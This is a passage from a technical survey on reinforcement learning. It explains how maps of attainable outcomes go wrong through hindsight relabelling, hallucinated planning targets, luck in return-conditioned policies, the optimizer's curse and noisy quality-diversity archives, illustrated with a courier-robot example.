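Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, for a total of 36 settings, mostly with 16 random seeds each and 150,000 steps per run. They compared expected utility with and without relabelling, and reported the difference in standard deviations between runs. First they fixed a flaw in the usual relabelling formula, which sets negative totals to zero before turning them into weights. Energy cost is always negative, so it could never receive weight. The fix eliminated the harm on one task.

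Even with the corrected formula, relabelling harmed 19 of the 36 settings, by up to four standard deviations. It helped in one and made no clear difference in the other 16. Relabelling harmed a three-objective hopper under all four algorithms but did not affect a humanoid under any of them.

To see whether the agents had lost part of their range, Bonin and colleagues defined *abandoned preference mass*. For each weighting w on a grid, let U(w) be the best weighted score among the outcomes on the relabelled agent's front, and U₀(w) the best score on the front of the agent trained without relabelling. The measure is the share of weightings for which

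U(w) < 0.9 · U₀(w)

For example, suppose the baseline courier can idle or take the shortcut, and a second courier can idle or take the night route. Up to w = 1/3, both do best by idling and score zero, so the second courier has abandoned nothing in that range. Above 1/3, the second courier always scores less than 90% of the baseline's score, so its abandoned preference mass is two thirds.

In the 19 harmed settings, the average was 69%. These exclusions are demonstrably false, because the baseline agents attained the better outcomes. The measure also tracked the loss of utility closely, with a rank correlation of −0.73. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure and the utility loss are both calculated from the same fronts. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure restates the harm as lost coverage and does not independently explain it.

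The case for the mechanism rests on other experiments. Noisy labels don't seem to be the main cause, since making them cleaner by averaging over the rest of the episode recovered only 7% of the loss on the hopper. The critics had learned the narrow range well, with smaller prediction errors on relabelled data than on the original requests in 34 of the 36 settings. On a two-objective hopper, replacing a quarter or half of the requests did no harm, replacing three quarters caused a loss of half a standard deviation, and replacing all of them caused a loss of 3.5. A minority of original requests seems to be enough to keep the critic trained across the range. Falls made things worse on the hopper, but they can't fully explain the problem, since two of the worst-affected tasks never end early.

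The repair that follows from this account is to train the learner on a blend of 75% requested and 25% achieved weighting, instead of replacing the requested weighting entirely. With the same blend used throughout, 16 of the 19 harmed settings returned to baseline, and abandoned preference mass in the harmed settings fell from 69% to 6%. The one setting that had gained from relabelling improved further, but one previously neutral setting got worse.

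An earlier paper, *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2026), seems to contradict these findings. Shianifar and colleagues added relabelling to one of the same four algorithms and found higher expected utility in four of six tasks and higher hypervolume in five. (Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that a front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point.) However, they kept the original requests, added weightings close to them, and tried relabelled shares of 30% to 70%. On the hopper, Bonin and colleagues found no harm from replacing up to half of the requests. These differences explain most of the conflict, but not the result on the humanoid, where Shianifar and colleagues report that expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613. They used five seeds and trained for twice as long,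 and the gains came late. Training time may be the reason, although Bonin and colleagues extended two slow tasks to 400,000 steps and still found no effect.

The failure may also be less general than its name suggests. Bonin and colleagues tested only continuous control with two or three objectives, using two kinds of critic. They make no claim about discrete actions, more objectives, or methods that train a separate policy for each compromise. They also can't exclude further flaws in the relabelling formula.

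### Measuring coverage without the true set

Abandoned preference mass can detect a missing outcome only if some other run has found it. If the baseline is the courier that never entered the garden, that courier gets a perfect score of zero even though half of its attainable set is missing.

Hypervolume has a similar weakness. Measured from zero parcels and 6 kWh, idling and the night route together dominate an area of 4, and adding the shortcut raises this to 10. A supervisor who sees only the 4 cannot tell that it is low. The reference point also changes how bad the omission looks. Measured from 10 kWh instead, the areas are 36 and 50.

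Researchers often add sparsity, a measure of how far apart neighbouring points on the front lie. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports dense coverage, based on these two measures, for a method that trains on randomly drawn linear weightings. The scores are good evidence that the method's fronts are larger and denser than its competitors', but not that they are complete, since a method can fill in the outward bulges of a front densely and still leave out the dents. One measure can also improve while the other worsens. Where Shianifar and colleagues extended a front, its points tended to end up further apart, which they attributed to the fixed training budget.

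Gaps between known points are easier to fill. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) identifies the larger missing regions in the current front and fine-tunes the policies around them. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) first obtained fronts that were dense along their edges and thin in the interior, then steered training towards the thin parts and visibly filled them. But a gap shows up only when there are points on both sides of it, and the courier's missing corner lies beyond the last known point. Reusing old data can't reveal that corner either. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) builds a front from agents that each trained on a single objective, along with their stored experience, and matches established methods with 0.001% of the samples. If none of those agents went into the garden, the front would presumably have the same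 gap as the data.

Another option is to measure where the agent has been. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) have the agent choose its own practice goals by multiplying an estimate of how reachable a goal is by one over the number of past visits. They combine the two because an agent seeking only novelty can chase places it can't get to, while one seeking only reachable goals stays where it already is. They report both coverage (the fraction of the space that the agent has visited at least once) and entropy (how evenly it has spread its visits). In their small tile worlds, every method reached full coverage, but entropy showed that some had barely visited parts of the map. Entropy can also mislead. On a swinging pendulum, it fell for their method because the agent had to pass through common positions repeatedly to build up speed for the rare ones.

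Neither measure distinguishes places the agent hasn't visited from places it can't reach. Both are black on Yang and colleagues' heat maps. The tile worlds were the only environments where the researchers knew exactly which places were reachable and could therefore count how often each method pursued unreachable goals. In those worlds, adding reachability to novelty cut that rate about eightfold. Their agent also picks its goals from stored experience, so it can't propose a place it has never encountered.

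*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that pursue a single goal, and treats low coverage in environments with irrelevant distractions as a sign of robustness. That is sensible when only one goal matters, but an agent trained this way is a poor guide to everything the environment allows.

A supervisor who doesn't know the true set of attainable outcomes can compare several runs, preferably from different methods. If one run produces an outcome that another lacks, the second run's map wrongly excludes it. Agreement between runs proves much less, because the methods may miss the same outcomes. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports success rates for every goal in Craftax, a survival game used as a research benchmark, and many of the goals were never achieved. Like empty cells in an archive, those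 failures alone don't show which goals are impossible.

When the environment's probabilities are known, a complete search is possible in principle. The algorithm in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* starts from one optimal deterministic policy and examines every policy that differs from it in a single state. It keeps the neighbours that lie on the Pareto front and repeats the step from each. The paper proves that this finds every corner of the front, assuming that policies may randomise. But evaluating each neighbour requires those probabilities, so the courier company would already need to know what happens behind the garden gate.

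## Targets that exist only in the learned approximation

A neural network trained on a few hundred outcomes also returns an output for any other outcome, because it is a formula that can be computed for any input. The network of Reymond and colleagues, for example, has one output per action and none that means "this can't be done", so even a request for a million parcels produces an action. A supervisor who maps the attainable outcomes using a network's predictions, or the requests for which it returns an action, can therefore include outcomes that no policy produces.

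### Between, beyond and across the data

*Interpolation* fills in the space between known outcomes. Suppose the courier's network has learned the night route, at (8, 5.5), and the shortcut, at (10, 5), and the customers don't allow it to choose between them at random. A request for 9 parcels and 5.25 kWh falls halfway between the two. At the garden gate, the night route goes left and the shortcut goes right, so a network that blends the two steering angles drives the robot into the gatepost. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) makes a similar assumption in its analysis, that a policy responds to an unfamiliar situation with a mixture of what it learned to do in familiar ones. Blending works well when intermediate actions have intermediate results. For example, a robot that can walk at two speeds can often walk at a speed between them.

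*Extrapolation* continues a pattern past the last known outcome. Between idling and the shortcut, each parcel takes half a kWh, so a network that extends the line predicts 14 parcels for 7 kWh, although no courier policy delivers more than ten. In a test problem used by Reymond and colleagues, a cart collects two kinds of ore and can hold 1.5 units in total. Most of the policies that the agent found fill the cart completely. Since the agent explores by requesting slightly more than its best past results, its requests sometimes exceed the cart's capacity. This does little harm in training, because the algorithm stores what the cart brought back and discards the request. But a map of the requests would include amounts of ore that the cart cannot hold.

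In the last kind of error, the target combines features that never occur together. The courier's records include days with ten parcels and days with no energy use, so the request (10, 0) passes any check made one column at a time. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, point out that a user could easily make this mistake by asking for the maximum return on every objective at once. The training data contains no such example, and competing objectives make the request impossible. Their agents instead learn which returns go with each preference weighting and request those.

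### States that a planning agent imagines

A full description of a state can contain many more bad combinations of values than an outcome vector with two numbers. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that generate their own targets as steps in a plan. A network called the *generator* proposes a target, which is a state or set of states, and the rest of the agent decides whether to aim for it. These targets can be unattainable for the same reasons as targets set by a supervisor. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) finds that most agents of this type accept the targets they generate without checking them.

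The main test environment is a grid world called SwordShieldMonster. The agent has to avoid lava, pick up a sword and a shield in either order, and then reach a monster. It can't drop either item, so once it picks one up, it can never return to a state where it lacks that item.

Zhao and colleagues write D_π(s, g) for the number of steps that policy π takes to first reach target g from state s. A target is feasible within τ steps if

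P( D_π(s, g) ≤ τ ) > 0

For a target that consists of a single state, with no time limit, they distinguish three classes:

- **G.0**: some policy can reach the state from s.
- **G.1**: the "state" does not belong to the environment, so no policy reaches it from anywhere. An example is a picture of the grid with no agent in it.
- **G.2**: the state exists, but no policy can reach it from s. Once the agent holds the sword, every state without the sword is in this class.

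Zhao and colleagues call G.1 and G.2 targets *hallucinated*. The same target can be G.2 from one state and G.0 from another, so a list of impossible outcomes compiled at the depot may be wrong once the agent has moved. When a target is a set of states, they prove that removing the unreachable members doesn't change the probability of reaching the set. The set is therefore infeasible only if all its members are. Feasibility is a weak condition, since it includes targets that the agent reaches only once in a million attempts.

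In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the generator's proposals were G.1 and about 5% were G.2. If 8% of proposals are impossible and the errors are independent, a plan that passes through three proposed states has a 22% chance of including at least one impossible state. The real figure could be higher, because planners choose the plan with the best estimate and an impossible state can make a plan look unusually short.

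### Learning to reject a target

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose leaves the generator alone and adds a *feasibility evaluator*, a network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from a state to a target. After each observed move from s to s′, the estimate changes in the direction of

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The value on the right is zero if s′ meets the target, and infinite if the episode ends at s′ without meeting it. For a reachable target, the zeros fix the estimates at the true distances. For an unreachable one, no move produces a zero. If the evaluator's first estimate is three steps from every state, its next is four, then five, and so on, without anyone labelling the target as impossible. In practice, the evaluator outputs a probability for each of 16 distances, the last of which covers everything too far away to count. A planner can add up the first few probabilities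 to get the chance of arriving within a deadline.

The estimated distance to an impossible target rises only if that target comes up in training, which rarely happens under the usual method, hindsight relabelling. If every training target is a state that the agent went on to reach, the evaluator gets no examples of unreachable ones. It has to estimate the distance to a hallucinated state from its resemblance to real states, which is strong because the generator learned from the same experience. The evaluator then assigns the state a short distance, and the planner accepts it. An evaluator trained on the same successes as the generator is therefore a poor check on it. Zhao and colleagues add that simply scaling up the training won't fix such errors.

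They change the examples instead. In their standard mixture:

- half of the training targets come from the same episode as the starting state;
- a quarter come from other episodes of the same task;
- a quarter are the generator's own proposals.

The second group exposes the evaluator to real states that the agent can't reach from its current state. Suppose the agent took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. Pairing a state that has only the sword with a target that has only the shield gives an example of G.2 that neither episode contains. The generator's proposals supply examples of G.1. The first group keeps the evaluator accurate about nearby, reachable targets, which matter most to a planner.

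Zhao and colleagues ran eight sets of experiments, with 20 independent runs for each result. In six sets, they attached the evaluator to existing agents: Skipper, which plans over a graph of candidate states; LEAP, which searches for a chain of subgoals; and Dyna, which learns from imagined single steps. They tested each agent in SwordShieldMonster and in a simpler world where it starts with both the sword and the shield, so G.2 targets can't arise. In the other two sets, they tested the evaluator alone on targets that were small groups of neighbouring cells.

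In the most detailed experiment, Skipper trained on 50 layouts of 12 × 12 cells for 1.5 million steps and was then tested on 80 new layouts with varying amounts of lava. With the evaluator, it made smaller errors about both G.1 and G.2 targets, chose them less often, and did better on the new layouts. LEAP also improved, but one bad subgoal ruins its whole chain. It failed so often on the large SwordShieldMonster grid that the researchers moved it to an 8 × 8 one. For Dyna, they discarded any imagined step that the evaluator rated less than 5% likely to be reachable in one move, and Dyna's value estimates and task performance both improved.

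The best mixture of examples depended on the environment. In the simpler world, where G.1 was the only danger, Skipper did best with extra generator proposals. In SwordShieldMonster, it did best with extra targets from other episodes. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of hallucination is common can use the standard mixture, but it won't always be the best.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to reject its own impossible targets in small grid worlds, where the true distances could be calculated. The evaluator was also fitted to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images, but there wasn't enough computing power to produce results.

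G.0 concerns whether *some* policy can reach the target, but the evaluator learns distances under the agent's *own* policy, so it describes the deliverable set. If the courier robot always drives past the garden gate, a perfectly trained evaluator will rate the flower bed as out of reach. That estimate is useful to someone ordering parcels today, but the owner of the flower bed should not rely on it, because the robot might reach the bed under a different policy.

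### A lucky day as a training example

A map can also be wrong about outcomes that really happened. Suppose the courier knows only the road and the night route, and the road's six parcels are now an average. The road crosses a drawbridge. On half of all days the bridge is down and the robot delivers ten parcels, and on the other half it is up and the robot delivers two. The night route still brings eight every day. The company records 100 days of each and trains a network to repeat whatever preceded the requested result:

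| Parcels requested | Road days with that result | Night-route days with that result | Route the network takes | Average delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 | road | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 | night route | 8 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | road | 6 |

The robot took the road on every ten-parcel day, so the network chooses the road when asked for ten, and the supervisor gets fewer parcels than by asking for eight. The mistake is to treat the state of the bridge as part of what the robot did, since the records are accurate and the network has learned them perfectly.

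*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes this problem for return-conditioned policies such as the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer is a network that predicts the next action from the history and a desired total reward. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. An agent trained on random play and asked for a reward of 1 takes the gamble on a third of its attempts and the safe action on the rest. Its average reward is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17, although the safe action would have given it 1 every time. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

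Paster and colleagues also prove exactly when a policy that has perfectly learned the action frequencies in its data will meet a goal on every run. They call such a goal *consistently achievable*. A goal is consistently achievable if and only if learning that a run ended in it would not change the probability of any state along the way, given the earlier states and actions. If we learn that a road day ended with ten parcels, the probability that the bridge was down rises from ½ to 1, so ten fails the test. Eight passes because a night-route day always brings eight.

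Their method, ESPER, groups the recorded runs so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond. It then labels each run with its group's average outcome and trains the policy on those labels. Every road day is labeled six, regardless of what happened at the bridge, and ten no longer appears among the outcomes in the data.

In a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile game with random elements, plain conditioning won 57% of games at its best setting, while ESPER won 81%. Increasing the data for plain conditioning twentyfold, to five million frames, made no difference. ESPER also did better at Connect Four against a partly random opponent, but the size of its lead is unclear because the paper gives plain conditioning's best average reward as 0.8 in a table and 0.2 in the text. Each result comes from three seeds. ESPER also needs a reasonably good model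 of the environment to form its groups.

Later papers describe the problem in similar terms. *ACT* (2023) attributes it to "blind optimism about the dynamics". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that requesting a high return selects actions whose returns have a good upper tail, although the supervisor usually wants a good average.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a later result that appears more reassuring. If an agent collects runs, keeps the successful ones and exactly imitates the actions in them, its success rate does not fall. This is compatible with the warning from Paster and colleagues, as the courier example shows. In the company's records, the robot takes each route half the time, averages seven parcels a day, and delivers ten on 25% of days. If success means ten parcels, a robot that imitates the successful days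 always takes the road. Its success rate doubles to 50%, consistent with the theorem, but its average falls to six. If success means at least eight parcels, the robot takes the night route two times out of three, its success rate rises from 75% to 83%, and its average rises to about 7.3.

The guarantee covers whatever the designer counted as success, and Russo warns that a threshold on returns can diverge from the real objective. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the agent will succeed when asked to. Imitation copies the actions but, as Russo says, "cannot re-create the luck". In his example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available gain. He considers this a safe way to fail, since anyone can see that the policy has barely changed. But a supervisor who saw only the successful runs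 could still record "success" as something the agent delivers.

### Conditioned policies that hit their targets

Conditioned policies often deliver what the user requests. Zhu and colleagues trained a family of them, Pareto-efficient decision agents, on 1.8 million recorded runs from six simulated robot tasks. The networks take a preference weighting and a desired return as inputs. The returns the agents achieved closely followed the requested targets within the range of the data, and in some cases also followed targets outside it. On a task that trades running speed against energy, the front of the better version had a hypervolume of 5.78 million, compared with 5.79 million for the expert policies that produced the data.

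Two features of these tasks and their data make accurate targeting easier. Paster and colleagues describe simulated locomotion as deterministic or nearly so, and in the tasks that Zhu and colleagues used, the starting position varies by at most a thousandth of a unit. A high return therefore comes mostly from good actions, and repeating those actions repeats the return. The recorded runs, 50,000 per data set, also covered many weightings, so most requests had close neighbours in the data. An element of chance, such as a drawbridge, would remove the first advantage, and data from a single route would remove the second.

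Success outside the data is harder to generalise from. The highest recorded return is only the best achieved so far, so a slightly higher request may be attainable. For the ore cart, the record and the physical limit coincide, so every request for more ore fails. The network's output looks much the same in both cases, so the supervisor has to run the policy to find out whether a request is attainable. Zhu and colleagues found more outcomes that fell short of the front for their hopping and walking robots than for the others. They also ran each setting five times and used the median for their fronts. The median is a fair measure of typical performance, but it can hide two bad runs out of five, which would matter to a clinic that needs its samples every morning.

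### Attainable outcomes that the network loses

Approximation error can also leave outcomes out of the estimated front, even when the training data contain them. Zhu and colleagues collected a second set of runs by randomly disturbing the expert policies' actions. On a hopping robot with three objectives, one version of their agent learned from these runs and produced a front with about a third of the hypervolume that the disturbed policies had achieved. The missing outcomes were attainable, since the disturbed policies had attained them, but the agent could not produce them on request. In an earlier design, the researchers fed in the preference weighting as a separate input, and it tended to have little effect on the network's actions. A supervisor who varied the weighting on such an agent would see little change and might conclude that the environment offered few compromises.

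A network can also fail to combine the good halves of two different runs. Suppose the courier can deliver five parcels in half a day through the garden, or three by road. In every recorded day, it took the garden for one half and the road for the other, for a total of eight. Taking the garden both times would deliver ten, but no recorded day reached that total, even though the courier has tried every action in every situation. If the supervisor asks for ten, nothing in the morning examples favors the garden, because both choices ended in eight.

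A method that estimates values step by step would learn that the best afternoon is worth five, add that to the morning's five or three, and correctly choose the garden twice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws this contrast in general terms and says that return-conditioned imitation may struggle when the combined path never appears in the data. *Free from Bellman Completeness* gives a counterexample in a deterministic environment where a Decision Transformer isn't guaranteed to act optimally even though the data cover every action in every state. The proof depends on the assumption about mixing familiar behaviour, so it doesn't show that every trained network will fail this way.

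Feasibility evaluators make the same kind of error. If training episodes are short, the evaluator's training data rarely pairs a starting state with a distant target that the agent could reach, so the evaluator may reject such targets as impossible. The generator's proposals can make this worse by taking up training time. This seemed to happen with Skipper in SwordShieldMonster, but the proposals made LEAP more accurate about reachable targets. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent that wrongly rejects a reachable target may choose a riskier alternative, including a hallucinated one.

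## Choosing the best-looking target from a noisy map

A map can mislead even when every entry on it comes from a real test. Traffic changes from day to day and meters have small errors, so results from a few test days rarely match a policy's long-run average. Even if these errors average zero for every policy, a supervisor who picks the entry with the best number should expect that policy's long-run average to be worse than the number.

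Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about business analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. That option tends to fall short of its estimate because it was selected for being the highest, even if the estimates themselves are unbiased.

### Why the highest reading is too high

Let vᵢ be the true average of policy i on one metric, and let vᵢ + eᵢ be the measured value, where the error eᵢ is zero on average. Call the policy with the highest measurement c, for "chosen", and the truly best policy b. Since c has the highest measurement,

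v_c + e_c ≥ v_b + e_b

and therefore

e_c ≥ e_b + (v_b − v_c) ≥ e_b

The last step holds because b is truly the best, so v_b − v_c can't be negative. The choice of b doesn't depend on the measurements, so e_b averages zero, and the average of e_c must be zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which doesn't require the errors to be independent or normally distributed. The average of e_c is zero only if the truly best policy always gets the highest measurement.

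In Smith and Winkler's basic case, three options have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of the three measurements exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average excess is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options.

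Suppose the courier company has a second depot with only one road. It trains 100 policies there, all of which truly average six parcels a day, and tests each for a single day. If the results have a standard deviation of one parcel, the best result will be about 8.5 parcels. A map that includes this result is too high by about 2.5 parcels, a false inclusion that occurs even though every meter worked and every tester was honest. If the company instead averages 25 days of tests for each policy, which takes 2,500 test days instead of 100, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and the best average is about 6.5.

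Equal options are the worst case. When one option is clearly better than the rest, noise seldom changes the winner, and the winner's measurement needs no luck to come first. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options separated by equal gaps, with gaps and disappointment both measured in standard deviations of the error:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment |
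|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper had much lower figures in the last column, such as 0.22 for a gap of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced these to a mistake in their simulation and published the values above in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. The corrected figures show that the curse shrinks slowly as the gap grows. At a gap of 1, the supervisor chooses the best option almost three times out of four but still overestimates it by half a standard deviation.

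Errors cause less selection bias when all the options share them. In another example from the 2006 paper, two equally good options each get an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is too high on average. If the errors are identical, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its average error is zero. A parcel counter with the same fault on every route therefore causes no selection bias, although it may still be wrong about all of them.

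The bias persists even when averaged over many separate choices. Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, considers a plan that picks the better-looking of two options in each of several situations. Suppose the courier company distinguishes ten kinds of weather and tests two equally good routes in each. The estimate for each chosen route is 0.56 standard deviations too high on average, and so is the forecast for the whole year. Gelman adds that the choices themselves aren't necessarily bad. The mistake is using the winning estimates as a forecast.

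That distinction holds when all the measurements are equally reliable. When they aren't, the supervisor can also choose the wrong option. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines ten boxes of coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. Nine of the boxes hold 45 coins, but their labels have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. The tenth has a reliable label of 50. Anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the tenth box.

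### How noise changes the outline

An outcome map has several metrics, and its outline extends in every direction. Let vᵢ now be the outcome vector of tested policy i, and let u be a list of weights that picks out a direction, such as "more parcels" or "more parcels and less energy". The true outcomes extend in that direction as far as the largest u·vᵢ. For errors that average zero,

E[ max over i of u·(vᵢ + eᵢ) ] ≥ max over i of u·vᵢ

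The policy that is truly furthest out in direction u has a measured position that averages to its true one. The furthest measured position in that direction is always at least as far out as this policy's, so on average it is at least as far out as the true maximum. This holds for any direction the supervisor cares about, so noise pushes the convex hull of the measured points outward on average. With two metrics, the measured outline is also longer on average, because the perimeter of a convex shape is the sum of its extents over all directions. Any single map may still fall short of the truth on one side.

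Noise inflates a map most where many tested policies are nearly equal, and least at a corner where one policy is far ahead of the others. Suppose the courier's two meters have independent errors, with standard deviations of 0.5 parcels and 0.5 kWh. The road, the night route and the shortcut lie on one straight edge of the true triangle. Measured at right angles to that edge, they are equal, so the furthest of their three readings lies on average 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.4, beyond it. Measured in parcels alone, the shortcut beats the night route by two parcels, or four standard deviations, so the highest reading exceeds the shortcut's true value by less than a thousandth of a parcel on average.

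Unexplored policies have the opposite effect, because the hull of the tested policies' true outcomes lies inside the attainable set and can be much smaller, as it was for the courier that never entered the garden. The usual remedy is to train more policies with more varied methods, but each extra policy is another chance at a lucky measurement. A company that doubles the number of policies and halves the testing of each may therefore include unattainable outcomes instead of excluding attainable ones.

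The two errors can also cancel out in a total such as the map's area. Suppose the robot knows only idling, the road and the night route, and its energy meter is inaccurate for a week. It records the road at 7.5 kWh instead of 6 and the night route at 5 instead of 5.5. The map's corners are then (0, 0), (6, 7.5) and (8, 5), and its area is 15, the same as that of the true attainable set. But only five eighths of the map overlaps that set. The rest consists of outcomes that no policy produces, such as six parcels for 7 kWh. The map also omits every attainable outcome above eight parcels. An engineer who compared the map with the true set by area, or by a similar total such as hypervolume, could conclude that the map was accurate.

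### Asking for "good enough"

A supervisor who asks for an acceptable range, as with the aspiration-based agents, often doesn't escape the curse. A satisficer accepts the first option that is good enough, and *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) defines the *satisficer's curse* as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Marks calls it more general than the optimizer's curse and the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. Picking the highest estimate is like applying a threshold set at the second-highest estimate.

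At the depot with one road, suppose the supervisor requires only that a policy's test result be at least eight parcels. A result has to be two standard deviations too high to qualify. The probability of that is 2.3%, so about 2.3 of the 100 policies will pass on average, all of them falsely. Their results average 8.4 parcels, but their true average is 6. The chance that at least one policy passes is 90%, so the supervisor will probably find something to order and not learn that every policy on the list passed by luck.

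If the supervisor lowers the requirement to at least five parcels, about 84 policies pass. Selection still inflates their readings, which average 6.3, but all of them deliver at least five parcels. In this case, the protection comes from the lower requirement, not from the supervisor's willingness to accept any policy that meets it.

The same pattern appears when the policies really differ. Suppose that at a third depot the policies' true averages are spread around six parcels with a standard deviation of 1, and that one-day tests again add noise with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation between readings is then real and half is luck, so a policy is on average only half as far from six as its reading suggests:

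| Supervisor picks a policy that reads | Expected true average | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |
| the highest of 100 (about 9.5) | about 7.75 | about 1.75 |

A target near the middle of the plausible range introduces little bias, because lucky and unlucky policies end up there about equally often. Any one policy may still miss the target, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 parcels, but it is as likely to do better as worse. A range with both an upper and a lower limit helps for the same reason, provided the range isn't far out in the tail.

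The policy with the highest reading falls furthest short of it, but still delivers more on average than any other policy in the table. A supervisor who wants as many parcels as possible should usually pick that policy and plan for 7.75 instead of 9.5. Asking for a middling amount is wiser when the supervisor has to make a promise, such as a contract with the clinic, and would lose more by breaking it than by delivering less than the maximum.

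With two metrics, the middle means the inside of the outline. A request for five parcels at 3.75 kWh is attainable and lies inside the courier's true triangle, more than 0.8 units from every edge, so an outline that has moved by 0.4 on one side still includes it. The request (10, 4), which the faulty meter made look attainable, is on a corner, where a single error determines whether the outline includes it.

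### Archives full of lucky entries

Quality-diversity archives repeat the selection thousands of times. MAP-Elites tests each solution only once, so a solution with a lucky score keeps its cell until another scores higher. The features are noisy too, so a policy may fill an empty cell because it behaved unusually on its only test. The archive will then show behaviour that the policy doesn't reliably produce.

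Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the damage on four simulated tasks: a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". They added random errors directly to the measurements of the first two. For the walker and the ant, they varied the starting position and speed of the joints, so that some policies were steadier than others. To find out what an archive really contained, they built a *corrected archive*:

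1. They ran every stored solution another 512 times.
2. They took the median of its scores and of each feature.
3. They placed it in a new grid according to those medians, and kept the best solution in each cell.

If the policy in the nine-parcel cell of the courier's archive averages six parcels per trip, the correction moves it to the six-parcel cell. The nine-parcel cell is then empty unless another policy belongs there.

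Earlier studies averaged 50 repeats. Flageat and Cully chose 512 after comparing smaller numbers of repeats with 16,384, which they treated as close to the truth, and finding that the error had levelled off by 512. Averages and medians did about equally well, and they kept the median to follow earlier advice. Both can mislead when a policy has two distinct behaviours. A courier that tosses a coin to choose between the road and the shortcut averages eight parcels, a number it never delivers, and its median could be either six or ten. Flageat and Cully acknowledge that taking the median of each feature separately can also describe a behaviour that no run showed.

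The benchmark scored each archive by adding up the quality of the solutions in all its cells. After correction, plain MAP-Elites scored lower than the methods designed for noise. It also had the largest proportional gap between the original and corrected scores. A crude variant that filled its grid with random solutions instead of improving on stored ones had a smaller gap on every task except the ant, and it had a better corrected archive on the walker. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites has a large gap because it keeps testing near-copies of its best solutions until one has a lucky run.

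Testing every new solution several times before storing it makes the map more accurate but leaves less of the budget for new solutions. With 1,024 tests per round, testing each solution eight times reduces the number of new solutions from 1,024 to 128. With the smallest budget, repeated testing did worse than plain MAP-Elites, and on the six-legged robot and the ant it did no better overall. Flageat and Cully suspect that, while keeping out solutions that only looked good by luck, it also rejects clumsy early walkers that could have led to good ones.

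Two of the new methods admit uncertain solutions to the archive and check them later. Each round, they retest every solution in the archive and update its average score, so a solution that scored well by luck loses its place within a few rounds. They also keep several reserves per cell in case the current holder turns out to belong in another cell. These methods did best on the ant, the hardest task. On the other three tasks, the best was an older method called Deep-Grid, which keeps a group of solutions in each cell and lets newcomers replace any of them, including the highest-scoring one.

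Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call an uncorrected archive of this kind an *illusory archive*. Their program, ARIA, repairs a finished archive. For each stored policy, it tests thousands of slightly altered copies and ranks them. Copies that land in the intended cell come first, ordered by score, followed by copies that miss it, ordered by distance from its centre. It then shifts the policy towards the better copies and repeats. Once it has steadied the existing entries, it searches from them for policies that reach neighbouring empty cells.

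Grillotti and colleagues compared corrected archives with 1,024 cells, in which each cell could contribute up to one point. These are the median scores over ten runs:

| Task | MAP-Elites | MAP-Elites with 32 tests per solution | Best version of ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 506 | 534 | 722 |
| Ant | 118 | 307 | 766 |
| Walker | 67 | 169 | 248 |

Grillotti and colleagues found that repeated testing helped on the ant task, although Flageat and Cully had found no benefit. The test budgets may explain the difference. Grillotti and colleagues allowed up to 430 million tests per run, compared with at most about 49 million in the earlier study, so repeated testing reduced exploration less.

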